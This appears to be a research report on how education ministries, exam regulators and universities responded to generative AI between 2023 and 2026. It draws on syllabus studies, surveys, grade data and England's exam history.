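Some of the ministries without guidance were not late, because nobody expected them to write any. Nine of the 18 systems made schools responsible for their own rules, within national law on data protection. Slovakia's government, for example, left schools to use generative AI as they saw fit. Counting Slovakia as a censored observation would treat that decision as a delay. Ministries could still advise schools that set their own rules, as in Czechia, where a national institute gave schools recommendations at the ministry's instruction.

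Ministries also had different worries from the lecturers marking essays. All 17 governments that answered a question about priorities named data protection and privacy as a concern, and 13 put it in their top three. Only nine named the possible loss of students' skills. This partly explains why a teacher could learn a lot about personal data from a national guideline but much less about what homework to set.

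### What governments had added by 2026

An annex to *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) describes guidance as the most common immediate response to generative AI. Spain, which had reported no guidance for the earlier comparison, published a guide in 2024. France, Ireland and Italy followed with national documents in 2025. France's goes beyond general encouragement by setting out permitted uses and conditions on data protection and transparency. In the United States, a 2025 presidential order set up a task force on AI education but did not specify what schools should allow.

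The annex lists examples, so it cannot show what share of countries had acted. It also cites a 2025 survey by European Schoolnet, a network of education ministries. Of the 23 countries that replied, ten reported that their strategies formally addressed generative AI, and another nine were developing or planning guidance or policies. The ten include countries whose strategies were only planned. Luxembourg was among the nine, although it had told the OECD about published guidance two years earlier. It may have been working on a new version, but anyone using only the 2025 survey would date its first response at least two years too late.

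The table below lists the responses that are easiest to date. Australia's October 2023 framework for schools was also advice.

| Date | Days since ChatGPT's release | Response | Advice or binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | 119 | England: education department's statement | Advice |
| 4 July 2023 | 216 | Japan: provisional guidelines | Advice |
| 7 September 2023 | 281 | UNESCO: guidance for governments | Advice |
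| June 2024 | About 560 | Australia: university regulator's demand for action plans | Binding demand for a plan, with the contents left to each institution |
| 26 December 2024 | 757 | Japan: version 2.0 | Advice |
| 2025 | 763 to 1,127 | France, Ireland and Italy: national documents | Mostly advice; France's sets conditions |
| 1 September 2025 | 1,006 | Beijing: compulsory AI lessons | Binding on schools |
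| 20 February 2026 | 1,178 | Philippines: departmental order | An order in form, though its title calls it guidelines |

### Japan's guidelines, step by step

Japan's record is unusually complete because its education ministry, MEXT, has numbered and dated each version of its guidelines. The provisional version of July 2023 was meant to help schools decide whether to use text-generating AI. According to Vidal and colleagues, teachers were to advise students against using AI for graded work and to check, for instance, whether the work drew on the student's own experience. For ungraded work, students could use AI if they checked their sources and named the tool and the prompts.

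MEXT (文部科学省) then tried the technology in a small number of schools. Its progress review, *学校教育におけるAI活用に関するこれまでの取組と今後の方向性* (2026), gives 66 pilot schools in the 2024 fiscal year and 281 in 2025. The 2026 total is 562, but that counts some schools more than once. The number of different schools is 478, out of more than 30,000 in Japan.

MEXT set up a study group of researchers, teachers and education officials in July 2024, and published version 2.0 of its *Guideline for the Use of Generative AI in Elementary and Secondary Education* on 26 December. The new version added checklists for staff and students and examples from the pilot schools. It neither banned AI nor required schools to use it.

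Nearly 18 months separated the two versions, but the formal revision began only when the study group was set up, five or six months before the second version. Some of the earlier wait was useful, since the ministry could not include examples from pilot schools until the pilots had run. But in the meantime schools had a provisional text about chatbots, while AI systems were becoming able to handle images and sound.

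Another 18 months later, on 30 June 2026, the ministry proposed version 2.1. Its review said that the existing text gave only general principles, and that unclear rules and fear of the risks were keeping schools from using AI where it would help. The ministry wanted to add concrete examples of when to use AI and when not to. In one, based on experts' comments about the pilot schools, 14- and 15-year-olds ask AI to reorder and correct their writing in a unit meant to teach them how to structure it. The new version would also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and how teachers should set and mark work that students might do with AI. The proposal gave no publication date.

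The review also includes schools' own reports of staff using generative AI for administrative work. The share of schools reporting no such use fell from 76.7% in the 2023 fiscal year to 58.9% in 2024 and 16.3% in 2025. The guideline may have contributed to the largest fall, which came in the year after version 2.0. But the ministry was also running training courses, and companies were building AI into search engines and classroom software, and the figures do not separate these effects. Even in 2025, only about 17% of schools reported that at least half their staff used AI for this work.

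### England's statement

England's Department for Education published its statement on 29 March 2023, one day after JCQ, the exam boards' joint council, issued its first guidance on AI. The department was quicker than Japan to revise its text, publishing a new version by 26 October, 330 days after ChatGPT's release.

According to Vidal and colleagues, the October version told schools and colleges to protect personal data, strengthen their cybersecurity, and keep students' work from being used to train AI models without proper consent or a copyright exemption. It referred teachers to JCQ's guidance for formal assessments, so the department relied on the exam boards to handle the problem that had first alarmed many schools.

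The statement was advice, but it referred to binding rules. JCQ could penalise students under its existing malpractice rules, and the department's separate guidance on keeping children safe online had a basis in law. Japan's guidelines also referred schools to laws on personal information. A forecaster who labels a document "non-binding" should check whether it mainly explains existing duties.

### UNESCO's meeting and guidance

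UNESCO cannot regulate schools, but it can bring governments together. On 25 May 2023, 176 days after ChatGPT's release, it held an online meeting of more than 40 ministers on generative AI in education. UN News reports that ministers discussed false and biased information from chatbots and how to fit the tools into exams and teaching, while UNESCO said teachers would need guidance and training. UNESCO promised to have guidelines ready for an event in Paris on 4 to 7 September.

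UNESCO published its guidance on the last day of that event, 105 days after the meeting. According to UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools*, the agency called on governments to regulate generative AI in education, protect users' privacy and consider a minimum age of 13 for classroom use. It also wanted institutions to check AI systems before students used them. UNESCO had a head start from its existing guide to AI for education policymakers and its recommendation on AI ethics. A fixed public date probably helped too.

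A few months after UNESCO's appeal, none of the 18 governments in the OECD comparison had a regulation in force. Laws usually take longer than that to pass, so this doesn't show that the appeal failed. But it does show that the date of international guidance is a poor substitute for the date of national rules. If a dataset recorded day 281 as every UNESCO member's first response, dozens of inactive governments would appear to have responded promptly.

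### Compulsory AI lessons

China went beyond advice when Beijing's education authorities required primary and secondary schools to teach at least eight hours of AI lessons a year, starting in the autumn term of 2025. In May of that year, China's education ministry had also issued national guidelines against primary pupils using open-ended text generators on their own.

Compulsory AI lessons address a different problem from a rule on AI-written homework, since a student who has learned how a language model works can still have one write an essay. The 1,006 days from ChatGPT's release are also a misleading measure of response time, because China's government had already called for AI courses in schools in a 2017 national plan. ChatGPT may have sped up that existing policy.

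Japan is taking longer to reach a similar point. 久遠 (2026) reports in *文科省、次期学習指導要領にAI活用を初明記 メディアリテラシー教育も強化へ* that a draft outline of the next national curriculum mentions the use of AI for the first time. Primary schools would start to follow the new curriculum in the 2030 fiscal year, more than seven years after ChatGPT came out. The ministry wants to revise its AI guidelines without waiting for the new curriculum, which seems sensible because guidelines can change several times in the life of one curriculum.

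The Philippine Department of Education (DepEd) issued its *Foundational Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence in Basic Education* (2026) as a numbered order to its officials and the heads of public and private schools. A researcher could code it as advice because of the word "guidelines" in the title, but the word "order" above the title suggests an instruction. To classify such a document, the researcher has to check which clauses require something and what happens if a school ignores them.

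### Whether earlier advice brought earlier local rules

National advice can be slow to pass through local authorities, as it was in Japan. 文部科学省's *「初等中等教育段階における生成AIの利用に関する暫定的なガイドライン」の改訂について（通知）* (2024), the ministry's notice accompanying version 2.0, asked prefectures to inform their own schools and the municipal education boards, which were to inform theirs. 徳島県教育委員会's *生成ＡＩ利用に関するＦＡＱ* (2025) answered Tokushima teachers' questions about the new version in October 2025, about nine months later. Kumamoto prefecture took about 15 months to publish version 1.0 of a guidebook for teachers based on the ministry's new version, 熊本県教育委員会's *学校における生成AIの利活用について* (2026).

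The city of Toda, near Tokyo, began using the second version of its guideline in October 2026, 21 months after the national one. Under it, primary pupils have started to talk directly to AI in lessons, according to 文部科学省's *埼玉県戸田市立戸田第二小学校のICTを活用した学びの様子を視察* (2026), the ministry's account of a visit by the education minister. Toda and Tokushima had both issued earlier versions, so these gaps measure how long they took to update their advice, not how long they took to first issue it. Three places are also too few to give a national average.

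Comparing countries also does not show whether early advice from ministries made a difference. British and American universities in the website study were about equally likely to have a ChatGPT policy by 2 May 2023, although the American ones had no comparable statement from a national ministry. But England's statement was only five weeks old by then and was not written mainly for universities. The figures do show that many universities wrote rules without waiting for a ministry.

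Even if countries with early national guidance also had early local rules, the guidance might not be the cause. Both could result from the same public alarm, or from officials who follow technology closely. Ministries also react to what schools and exam boards have already done. A fair test would collect dates for local rules in all 18 of the OECD's systems by the same method, and check whether local bodies sped up after the national guidance appeared.

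England gives some reason for doubt, because three years after the Department for Education's statement, Ofqual was still asking school leaders to check that their policies covered AI.

A regulator can be more forceful than a ministry that only makes suggestions. In June 2024 Australia's university regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), asked every higher education provider for an action plan on the risk that generative AI posed to the integrity of its degrees. Providers need TEQSA's registration to operate, so they could not treat the request as optional, and someone at each provider had to take responsibility for the plan.

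TEQSA's demand came too late to speed up first rules at Australia's best-known universities, since most of those in the website study already had a policy by May 2023, more than a year earlier. The demand could have made more difference to small colleges, which the study did not cover, and to assessment, where a first rule often changes little. An action plan is only a promise of future work, so to find out whether the demand changed anything, TEQSA could compare the assessments each provider promised to redesign with the ones its students sat a year or two later.

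## Checking whether the rules changed teaching and assessment

Researchers can use syllabi to compare AI rules with grading across thousands of courses, because a US syllabus usually includes both the instructor's rule on AI and how much each piece of work counts towards the grade. At 25 American institutions, the share of syllabi with a rule on AI rose from under 1% before ChatGPT to more than half by autumn 2025. Over the same three years, the share of the grade that came from essays fell by only about 1.5 percentage points.

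### How to test for a change in practice

A fair test tracks the same courses over time. Essays make up about 8% of the grade in business courses and 20% in the humanities, so adding many business courses would lower a university's average essay weight even if no instructor had changed anything. The test also needs several years of syllabi from before ChatGPT, because essay weight may already have been falling.

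In *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, Light (2026), an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ran a similar test on about 1.1 million syllabi from 400,000 courses. Light had a language model extract the grading scheme and any AI policy from each syllabus and quote the exact lines it took them from. Light then separated the graded work that students could more easily hand to AI (essays and homework) from the rest (exams, participation, presentations and lab work).

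Language models sometimes invent things, so a person checked the output for 250 syllabi. The model got the full grading scheme right in 85% of them. Most of its mistakes were missing schemes or subtotals counted as extra pieces of work, and the mistakes did not seem to cluster in particular fields or years. Such errors make a small change harder to detect but are unlikely to create a false trend.

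Light also checked whether instructors were simply pasting more standard text into their syllabi around the time of ChatGPT's release. If they were, statements about disability support and acknowledgements of Indigenous land should also have become more common. Neither rose sharply, so the rise in AI policies was probably a response to AI.

The sample leans heavily towards Texas, where a state law makes universities post their syllabi online. Of the 25 institutions the paper lists, 14 are in Texas, and they supplied nearly half of the listed syllabi. The paper is still a working draft, and its counts are inconsistent. It gives the number of institutions as 20 in one place and 25 in others, and the syllabi listed for each institution add up to about 634,000, well short of 1.1 million. These discrepancies matter less than they would in a study comparing one university with another, because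 Light compares each course with its own past. It is harder to say whether the results hold for small private colleges, which the sample mostly lacks.

### Rules spread much faster than assessments changed

The few AI policies from before autumn 2022 mostly dealt with translation software in language courses or automated monitoring of online exams. By autumn 2025, about 60% of syllabi had an AI policy, and most of these policies restricted what students could do. Fields where AI could do a lot of the coursework adopted policies sooner, but the others had caught up by then.

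Grading changed far less. Light found that essays fell from 13% of the average grade in 2022–23 to about 11.6% by autumn 2025, a relative drop of 11%. Participation and presentations together went from nearly 16% to about 17%, a relative rise of 7%. The weight of exams stayed roughly the same. These changes are in the direction one would expect from instructors worried about ChatGPT, but they were much smaller than those instructors made during the pandemic.

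Grade weights can miss real changes. An instructor who moves a 20% essay from home into a supervised classroom has removed much of the opportunity to use ChatGPT, yet the syllabus may still list an essay worth 20%. Weights can also overstate change, since a participation mark may depend on online discussion posts that ChatGPT can write. A researcher would have to read the assignment briefs to catch such cases.

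Light did check whether exams were supervised, which the weights would not show. A program searched the syllabi of in-person courses for phrases such as "take-home exam" and "open-book". In 2022–23, between 5% and 15% of courses had an unsupervised exam, depending on the kind of course and institution. The share had risen sharply during the pandemic and fell after ChatGPT's release.

Many instructors would have returned to the exam hall after the pandemic even without ChatGPT, and Light accepts that some of the fall in unsupervised exams may be a return to normal. How much depends on whether their share fell below its pre-pandemic level, and the paper contradicts itself on this. Its results section puts the share below that level by 2024–25, but its conclusion says that unsupervised exams were still more common in 2025–26 than in the year before the pandemic. The end of the pandemic might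 explain the whole fall if the share stayed at or above its old level, but cannot if the share dropped below it.

Evidence from another university favours the explanation that assessment was returning to normal after the pandemic. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used syllabi from a large public university in the American Midwest to measure how much of each course's grade came from work that students could do with AI, out of the instructor's sight. For the typical student, this share was half or less before the pandemic and nearly all in the 2020–21 academic year. It had dropped to about 60% by the time ChatGPT came out and stayed between 50% and 63% in the following years, with no visible break after the release.

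Assessment moved a long way towards supervised work between 2021 and 2024, but most of that change came before ChatGPT's release. If the researchers had compared only those two years, they might have called it a response to ChatGPT. As late as winter 2025, the typical student's grade still depended more on unsupervised work than it had before the pandemic.

### The rules themselves became more permissive

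A count of policies does not distinguish a ban from 2023 from detailed permissions written in 2025. *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (Chirikov, 2026) examines what the policies required, using 31,692 syllabi from 2021 to 2025 at one large public university in Texas. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026), the strict rules that followed ChatGPT's release eased in every discipline except the arts and humanities.

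The share of the course materials that treated AI mainly as an academic integrity issue fell from 63% in spring 2023 to 49% by autumn 2025. Over the same period, the share telling students to acknowledge their use of AI rose from 1% to 29%. The share describing AI as a tool for learning rose from almost none to only 11%.

By then many instructors had also begun to set different rules for different uses of AI. Among the policies that mentioned each use, 79% prohibited AI for drafting or revising, 65% for reasoning or problem-solving, 20% for coding and other technical work, and 17% for editing and proofreading. Instructors who want to know whether students can build an argument may not mind if software corrects their punctuation.

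Igor Chirikov, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Times Higher Education that bans tended not to last, "possibly because they are hard to enforce". That may be right, but the rules that replaced them are not obviously easier to enforce. If a rule permits AI for proofreading but not for drafting, the instructor has to work out which the student used it for, usually from the finished essay alone. A requirement to acknowledge AI use depends on students' honesty.

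The shift is still useful evidence about speed. Instructors at this university substantially rewrote their rules within about two and a half years, without a university-wide mandate on students' use of AI. Some also changed their practice by adding assignments in which students were expected to use it. The university may be one of those in Light's sample, so the two studies should not count as fully independent.

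### Why instructors report more change than syllabi show

Surveys of instructors suggest much more change than Light found. D2L's *New Research Reveals AI Use Has Reached a Tipping Point* reports that 47% of the more than 1,500 American instructors in Tyton Partners' 2026 survey were modifying assessments because of AI. The 47% consisted of 24% who were redesigning work around AI, for example by having students criticise a chatbot's answer, and 23% who were going back to in-class or supervised formats such as handwritten exams. The remaining 54% had not changed their assessments significantly (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

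Sources differ on what the 47% measures. D2L's *How Faculty Respond to AI in Assessment Is Defining Student Outcomes* gives it as the share who named assessment design as the "number one practice" they were modifying. The plainer version is probably right because it matches the sum of the two groups.

It is hard to establish even how many faculty have rules on AI. Of the 1,057 American faculty members Watson and Rainie surveyed in November 2025 for *The AI Challenge*, 87% had created rules for their students' use of AI. In a survey by the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, almost half of faculty reported a formal classroom policy. Watson and Rainie drew their sample from people already known to a national association of colleges and warn that it is not scientific. Many of their respondents may also have counted an announcement in class or a line in an assignment as a rule,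 though others would not call either a formal policy.

| What the source measured | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Syllabi with an AI policy, autumn 2025 | About 60% | Light |
| Faculty who had created AI rules for students | 87% | Watson and Rainie |
| Faculty with a formal classroom policy on AI | Almost half | College Board |
| Faculty modifying assessments because of AI | 47% | D2L |
| Students who said their instructor had adjusted assessments | 52% | D2L |

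Self-reports and syllabi can both be accurate and still disagree. An instructor who replaces one take-home quiz out of ten can truthfully report modifying assessments, but average grade weights will hardly change. Another might keep the same essay and add a short conversation about it that may never appear in the syllabus. The timing also differs a little, since Light's last syllabi date from the academic year in which Tyton Partners ran its survey.

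Instructors may also overestimate how much students notice, or give the answer that makes them look conscientious. For example, Every Learner Everywhere's *Time for Class 2026 Highlights the Intersection of AI-Integrated Assessment* reports that in the same survey, 61% of faculty said they assigned real-world projects, but only 26% of students reported completing one.

The students' 52% looks like good confirmation of the instructors' 47%, but it is weaker than that. A student has several instructors and needs only one of them to have changed something. If every student had four instructors who made their decisions independently, 52% of students would see at least one change even if only 17% of instructors had made one:

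1 − (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83) ≈ 0.52

Real students differ in how many instructors they have, and some may have answered with only one in mind. The calculation shows only that similar percentages from instructors and students can reflect different amounts of change.

### Between the written rule and the student

New rules can also fail to change what students do. *It's OK Because* (2026), a study based on syllabi and interviews with students, separates five things that are often all called a course's AI policy: what the instructor intends, what the syllabus states, how the student understands it, what the student personally thinks is acceptable, and what the student does. Any of these can differ from the others. One student's syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas, and the student took this as permission to copy and paste its text. Others mixed up the rules of different courses. Many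 knew the rule but followed one that made more sense to them.

Student surveys differ on whether banning AI would reduce its use. In Contractor and Reyes's Middlebury survey, 52.5% of students said they would be likely or extremely likely to use AI if its use were unrestricted, and the share was 39 percentage points lower under a ban. Requiring students to cite AI lowered the share to only 40.9%, about the same as having no explicit policy. By contrast, Every Learner Everywhere reports that most AI users in the Tyton Partners survey said a ban would not stop them in most cases.

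The Middlebury students rated all the policies in one question, which probably encouraged them to give different answers for each. They were also predicting how they would act under hypothetical rules, and it is easy to say you would comply with a rule you don't face. The Tyton Partners answer came only from students who already used AI. A ban probably deters some students, but neither survey shows how many, because neither measured what students did.

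Faculty have little confidence in the rules. Tyton Partners found that 22% of faculty at institutions with a central policy called it effective, compared with 44% of administrators. D2L reports that half of faculty do not believe their policy works, so more than a quarter presumably had no firm view. Only 13% of faculty thought the policy was effective where the institution banned AI entirely, compared with 30% where assignments used AI. These figures are opinions, and an instructor who cannot tell which essays came from a chatbot will struggle to judge whether a policy has reduced their number.

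### What would count as effective control

Effective control requires defining the problem before measuring it. If the problem is that students get marks for work they did not do, the relevant measure is how much AI raises marks on unsupervised work. If the problem is that students learn less, accurate grades are not enough, because a student who let ChatGPT do the homework all term could fail a supervised exam and deserve the grade, but would still have missed the learning.

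Grades offer some evidence on the first problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) followed 319 courses with about 507,000 enrolments at the same Texas university from 2018 to 2025. Chirikov used syllabi published just before ChatGPT's release to calculate the share of each course's tasks that involved writing or coding, which AI did best, and then compared how grades changed in courses with more and fewer of these tasks.

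After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with none. Few courses are at either extreme. In the average course, writing and coding made up about a quarter of the tasks, so the estimate implies a rise of about three points.

The rise was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more of the grade. Having more writing and coding tasks made no clear difference to the share of A grades in courses that gave take-home work a below-average weight, but the effect was 16 points larger in courses that gave it an above-average weight. If students had been learning more with AI's help, their exam marks should have improved too. The share of tasks involving oral presentations, which AI could not give for the student, did not predict any change in grades.

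By 2025, 63% of the courses in the study had an AI policy, but grades had still risen in the pattern one would expect if students were handing in work done by AI. This is a bad sign for the rules, although grades might have risen more without them. Comparing courses with and without a policy would help only a little, because instructors whose courses were most exposed to AI were also the most likely to write one. A better test would be whether the increase shrank in courses that later moved marks from homework to supervised work.

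Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found less to worry about. They estimated that ChatGPT raised average grades by between 0.01 and 0.07 points on a four-point scale in a course graded entirely on work students could use AI for, compared with a course with no such work. The estimate depends on whether the pandemic's effects on grading had worn off by 2023, which they could not determine from their data. Only the 0.07 estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. They could rule out an effect above 0.11 points, less than half the step from a B− to a B.

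They also checked whether grades still reflected students' earlier performance. Before the pandemic, an extra 100 points on the SAT went with a grade about 0.21 points higher in the same course. This relationship weakened somewhat in general, but not detectably more in courses open to AI. So grades in those courses were probably still of some use, at least for ranking students.

Chirikov's estimate for average grades was 0.12 points, close to the upper limit at the Midwestern university, though the two studies define an exposed course differently. Both results are consistent with a modest increase in grades. Small effects on grades would not prove that rules had worked, because instructors may have started marking more harshly or expecting more from take-home essays. Honest students would then get lower grades for the same work, while the average grade stayed the same.

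### Detection software

The evidence for AI-text detectors, which are meant to control AI use without any change to assessment, is poor. In 2023 tests at New York University Abu Dhabi, disguised text nearly always evaded detection. Both the detectors and the chatbots have changed since, so a university should run its own test, including disguised text, rather than assume that the same error rates apply today.

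A detector with a small error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay and 120 of them paste in AI-written text, roughly the share of British undergraduates who admitted doing so in the latest poll. A hypothetical detector that catches 80% of these essays and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones would flag 96 guilty students and about 18 innocent ones, so roughly one accusation in six would be false.

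Now suppose the 120 students learn to disguise the text, and the detector catches only 5% of it, as in the Abu Dhabi tests. It would still flag 18 innocent students but only six guilty ones, so three-quarters of the accusations would be false.

An AI detector's result could still give an instructor a reason to talk to a student or look at earlier drafts. It is much weaker as the main evidence in a misconduct case, because there is no copied source for the instructor to show or the student to inspect.

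### Supervised work

There is better evidence for supervision. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) reports that 41 students in a spring 2025 data science course averaged about 93% on take-home knowledge checks, where they could use AI, and 63% on supervised exams, where they could not.

Some of that 30-point gap must have other causes. Short checks at home are often easier than exams, and students can look up answers without any AI. There is also no equivalent comparison from before ChatGPT. Chirikov's results are more persuasive because they compare changes over time. In courses where take-home work counted for less, having more writing and coding tasks had little effect on grades, as one would expect if supervised assessment protects grades. But those courses already used exams before ChatGPT existed, and a literature course that switched to exams now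 might not get the same result.

The Tyton Partners survey, by contrast, seems to support redesigning assessments over returning to supervised formats. According to D2L, 66% of the instructors who returned to supervised formats named cheating as a challenge, compared with 54% of those who redesigned their assessments around AI. D2L, which sells teaching software with AI features, links redesign to better results. An equally good explanation is that instructors with the worst cheating were the quickest to bring back exams. Deciding between these explanations would require figures from before each instructor made the change.

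A supervised exam cannot test everything that a long essay can, though Scotland's supervised history essay avoids some of this limitation.

A university could find out which approach works by randomly assigning seminar groups in the same large course to either a take-home essay with a clear AI rule or an essay that students research at home and write in class. All the students would sit the same supervised test at the end. If the take-home groups got higher essay marks but did no better on the test, the university would have good evidence that the rule was not controlling AI use. The test would also show whether the students who wrote in class had learned more.

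## Explaining why some changes took weeks and others years

The American universities that barely changed their grading after ChatGPT had changed it within weeks in spring 2020, in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic affected many of the same instructors, exam boards and ministries less than three years before ChatGPT, and it also made it hard to know who had done a piece of work. Since education was able to change quickly then, its slow response to ChatGPT needs a more specific explanation. The best single explanation is that the pandemic made the old assessment methods impossible, while institutions could keep using them after ChatGPT, even though the results were less informative. The time it takes to replace a qualification explains much of the remaining delay in England's exam system.

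### The pandemic and ChatGPT in the same syllabi

Light's collection of syllabi covers both the move to online teaching in spring 2020 and the arrival of ChatGPT. When teaching moved online, the weight of exams in the average grade shifted by about 2.1 percentage points and the weight of homework by about 1.8. These changes happened within one semester and lasted for years. Light describes the response to ChatGPT as roughly ten times smaller and slower.

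The factor of ten describes the speed of the change better than its size. Essays' share of the average grade fell by about 1.4 percentage points between autumn 2022 and autumn 2025, which is two-thirds of the pandemic's shift in exam weight. But that took six semesters, so the rate was about 0.23 points a semester, roughly a ninth of the pandemic rate. The comparison is rough because it compares essays with exams. Most of Light's institutions are also in Texas, where in-person teaching was back by autumn 2021, so the national change during the pandemic was probably larger.

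The two changes also went in opposite directions. In 2020 instructors quickly moved marks from exams to homework, which students could do anywhere. That shift made cheating easier, and after ChatGPT came out instructors needed to move marks back to exams.

Light explains the difference mainly by whether instructors could carry on as before. An instructor in spring 2020 could not hold an exam in a closed building, so they had to change something. In spring 2023 the same instructor could still set, collect and grade the usual essay, although the grade was a weaker measure of what the student knew.

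### England's cancelled exams

England's exam system moved even faster in 2020, although neither the education department nor Ofqual had a plan for losing a whole summer of exams. Oldroyd (2025) described the sequence to the public inquiry into the pandemic in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*. On 16 March officials still recommended that exams go ahead. The government was undecided late in the morning of 18 March, but by 2.35 that afternoon the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual's chief regulator that there would be no exams. The department has found no document showing exactly how ministers reached the decision.

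Replacing the exams took much longer than cancelling them. The dates below come from Oldroyd's statement, Ofqual's *How GCSEs, AS & A levels will be awarded in summer 2020* (2020) and Tes's *A-level and GCSE grades U-turn* (2020).

| Date in 2020 | Days since the decision | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | 0 | Ministers cancelled the summer exams |
| 31 March | 13 | Williamson formally directed Ofqual to arrange replacement grades |
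| 3 April | 16 | Ofqual asked schools for an estimated grade for each student and a rank order |
| 15 April | 28 | Ofqual opened a consultation on the details |
| 22 May | 65 | Ofqual confirmed how its statistical model would adjust schools' estimates |
| 13 August | 148 | A-level students received their results |
| 17 August | 152 | Ofqual dropped the model and used the schools' estimates |

The model's A-level grades lasted four days. EdCentral reported that nearly 40% of them were lower than teachers had predicted. Williamson said the inconsistencies were too great for appeals to resolve, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Officials had warned in their advice of 16 March that adjusting teachers' estimates would probably lower them and lead to "a high level of challenge".

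The model was meant to stop grades from rising sharply. England got grades to students on time but did not control grade inflation. When GCSE students received teachers' grades on 20 August, the share of top marks in England reached a record, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *How the A-level and GCSE exam grading fiasco led to record results* (2020).

### Does the old method still work?

GCSE computer science is a good test of whether institutions also move quickly when a method fails outside a pandemic. From 2018, a programming task that students completed under supervision in school was due to count for 20% of the grade. The exam boards released the tasks on 1 September 2017, and students soon found them online with worked solutions. Ofqual consulted from 27 November to 22 December. On 8 January 2018, 129 days after the tasks were released, it announced in *Revised arrangements for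 GCSE computer science* (Ofqual, 2018) that the task would no longer count towards the grade. The first students affected were due to sit their exams that summer.

Some boards had argued that the task was worth only 20% of the marks, and some said they expected to catch students who cheated. Ofqual (2018) replied that a student near a grade boundary could still gain a grade unfairly, and that not all the boards had noticed the online solutions quickly. The boards could make the same arguments today about A-level history coursework, which is also worth 20% and still counts towards the grade.

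The most likely reason for the difference is that Ofqual could see the leak and show the boards the web pages and their view counts. A student who uses ChatGPT at home leaves no comparable evidence, so the regulator has to act on suspicion. A method can therefore fail for years before anyone changes it if nobody can show that it is failing.

Institutions can also respond quickly when nothing has failed. New York City blocked ChatGPT within weeks, while lessons carried on as usual. Blocking a website took little effort and was easy to undo.

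### The cost of redesign

The amount of work a change requires can't fully explain how long it took. Most American instructors added a paragraph on AI to their syllabi, but few changed their grading much, which fits the idea that institutions make easy changes first and put off harder ones. Yet redesigning a course in spring 2020 was also a lot of work, and instructors did it with almost no notice.

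Light adds that if the burden of changing their grading were the main obstacle, instructors in the fields most exposed to AI should have been the most willing to take it on, since they had the most to gain. They changed their grading only slightly more than others did. This is reasonable but not decisive evidence against that explanation, because the exposed fields include English, where a long essay is hard to replace with anything less burdensome. The instructors with the most to gain may therefore also have faced the greatest burden.

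Running costs probably matter as well. A supervised essay, unlike homework, needs a room and an invigilator every time a student writes one. Moving to supervised essays in response to ChatGPT therefore costs more each year than the move universities made in 2020 to work done at home.

Keeping a weak assessment method is also a burden, but it may fall on different people than the burden of reform. The boards tried to protect the computer science task with shorter time windows and monitoring visits. Teachers had to police their students closely and could not discuss the task with colleagues at other schools. Ofqual concluded in *Decisions on future assessment arrangements for GCSE (9 to 1) computer science* that this put unreasonable pressure on them. Teachers who now check history essays for signs of ChatGPT are in a similar position, and a regulator that considers only the burden of reform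 will overlook their work.

### How long an English qualification takes

A new English qualification takes about five years from consultation to first exam. The planned GCSE in natural history shows where the time goes:

1. The education department asks for views on what students should learn. For natural history, Department for Education's *GCSE natural history proposed subject content* (2026) was open from 12 June to 4 September 2026.
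2. Ofqual asks for views on how boards should assess it. Ofqual (2026) opened that consultation on 30 November.
3. Ofqual sets the rules, the boards write their courses, and Ofqual checks and approves them.
4. Schools start teaching the course in September 2029.
5. The first students sit the exams in summer 2031.

The course itself takes nearly two of the five years, and Ofqual could not shorten that by working faster. The middle stage is less predictable and can get longer. No exam board would give Schools Week a timetable for a planned sign language GCSE when it was reporting *British Sign Language GCSE unlikely before 2028*. Schools Week's *‘Risky’ MFL GCSE reforms get go ahead* reported that the government had delayed new language GCSEs by a year, to September 2024, partly to give boards and schools more time. Students first sat those exams in 2026.

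A-levels come later in the current round of reform. The exam board AQA expects the first exams in reformed subjects in 2033 and 2034. In April 2026 Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told Booth that the reform was the time to ask whether coursework could be secure enough to include. If Ofqual had left A-level history until then, students would have received the first grades under new rules more than ten years after ChatGPT's release. Ofqual promised in November to propose changes sooner, which suggests that it did not want to wait that long.

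However, officials have sometimes changed qualifications without waiting for the usual calendar. Ofqual changed computer science partway through a course. It also excluded coursework from grades in the extra exams it arranged for autumn 2020, except in art and design, according to Camden's *GCSE and A-level autumn series grades to be based only on exams*. A-level history has therefore already been graded once without its coursework. Only 46% of consultation respondents agreed with the decision, and 39% disagreed. In February 2026, according to Ofqual, the education department changed its content expectations for current GCSEs in mathematics, physics and combined science rather than waiting for the new versions.

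Removing an assessment takes much less time than replacing it. In computer science, Ofqual took four months to stop counting the programming task towards the grade. The replacement exams did not arrive until summer 2022, more than four years later. Until then, programming and related skills counted for 15–20% of the grade instead of the intended 30%. Ofqual thought the boards would design better exams with more time, and AQA said that even 2022 was too soon.

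At universities, calendars can explain delays of only months, because most courses start afresh at least once a year. Some universities used those restarts to improve their rules step by step. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) describes a small private university that spent five semesters developing and introducing a policy under which each assignment had to prohibit, permit or require AI. But most American instructors did not redesign their assessments, even though they had a fresh start every term.

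### Who has the power to change things

Divided authority should slow any change that needs several bodies to agree, and authority over England's exams is very divided. In its March 2026 letter on AI misuse, Ofqual reminded the boards that they were responsible for ensuring that coursework was authentic (*Letter to awarding organisation Chief Executives about malpractice*). Bauckham told Booth that the boards also had "business strategies" that he did not have to follow.

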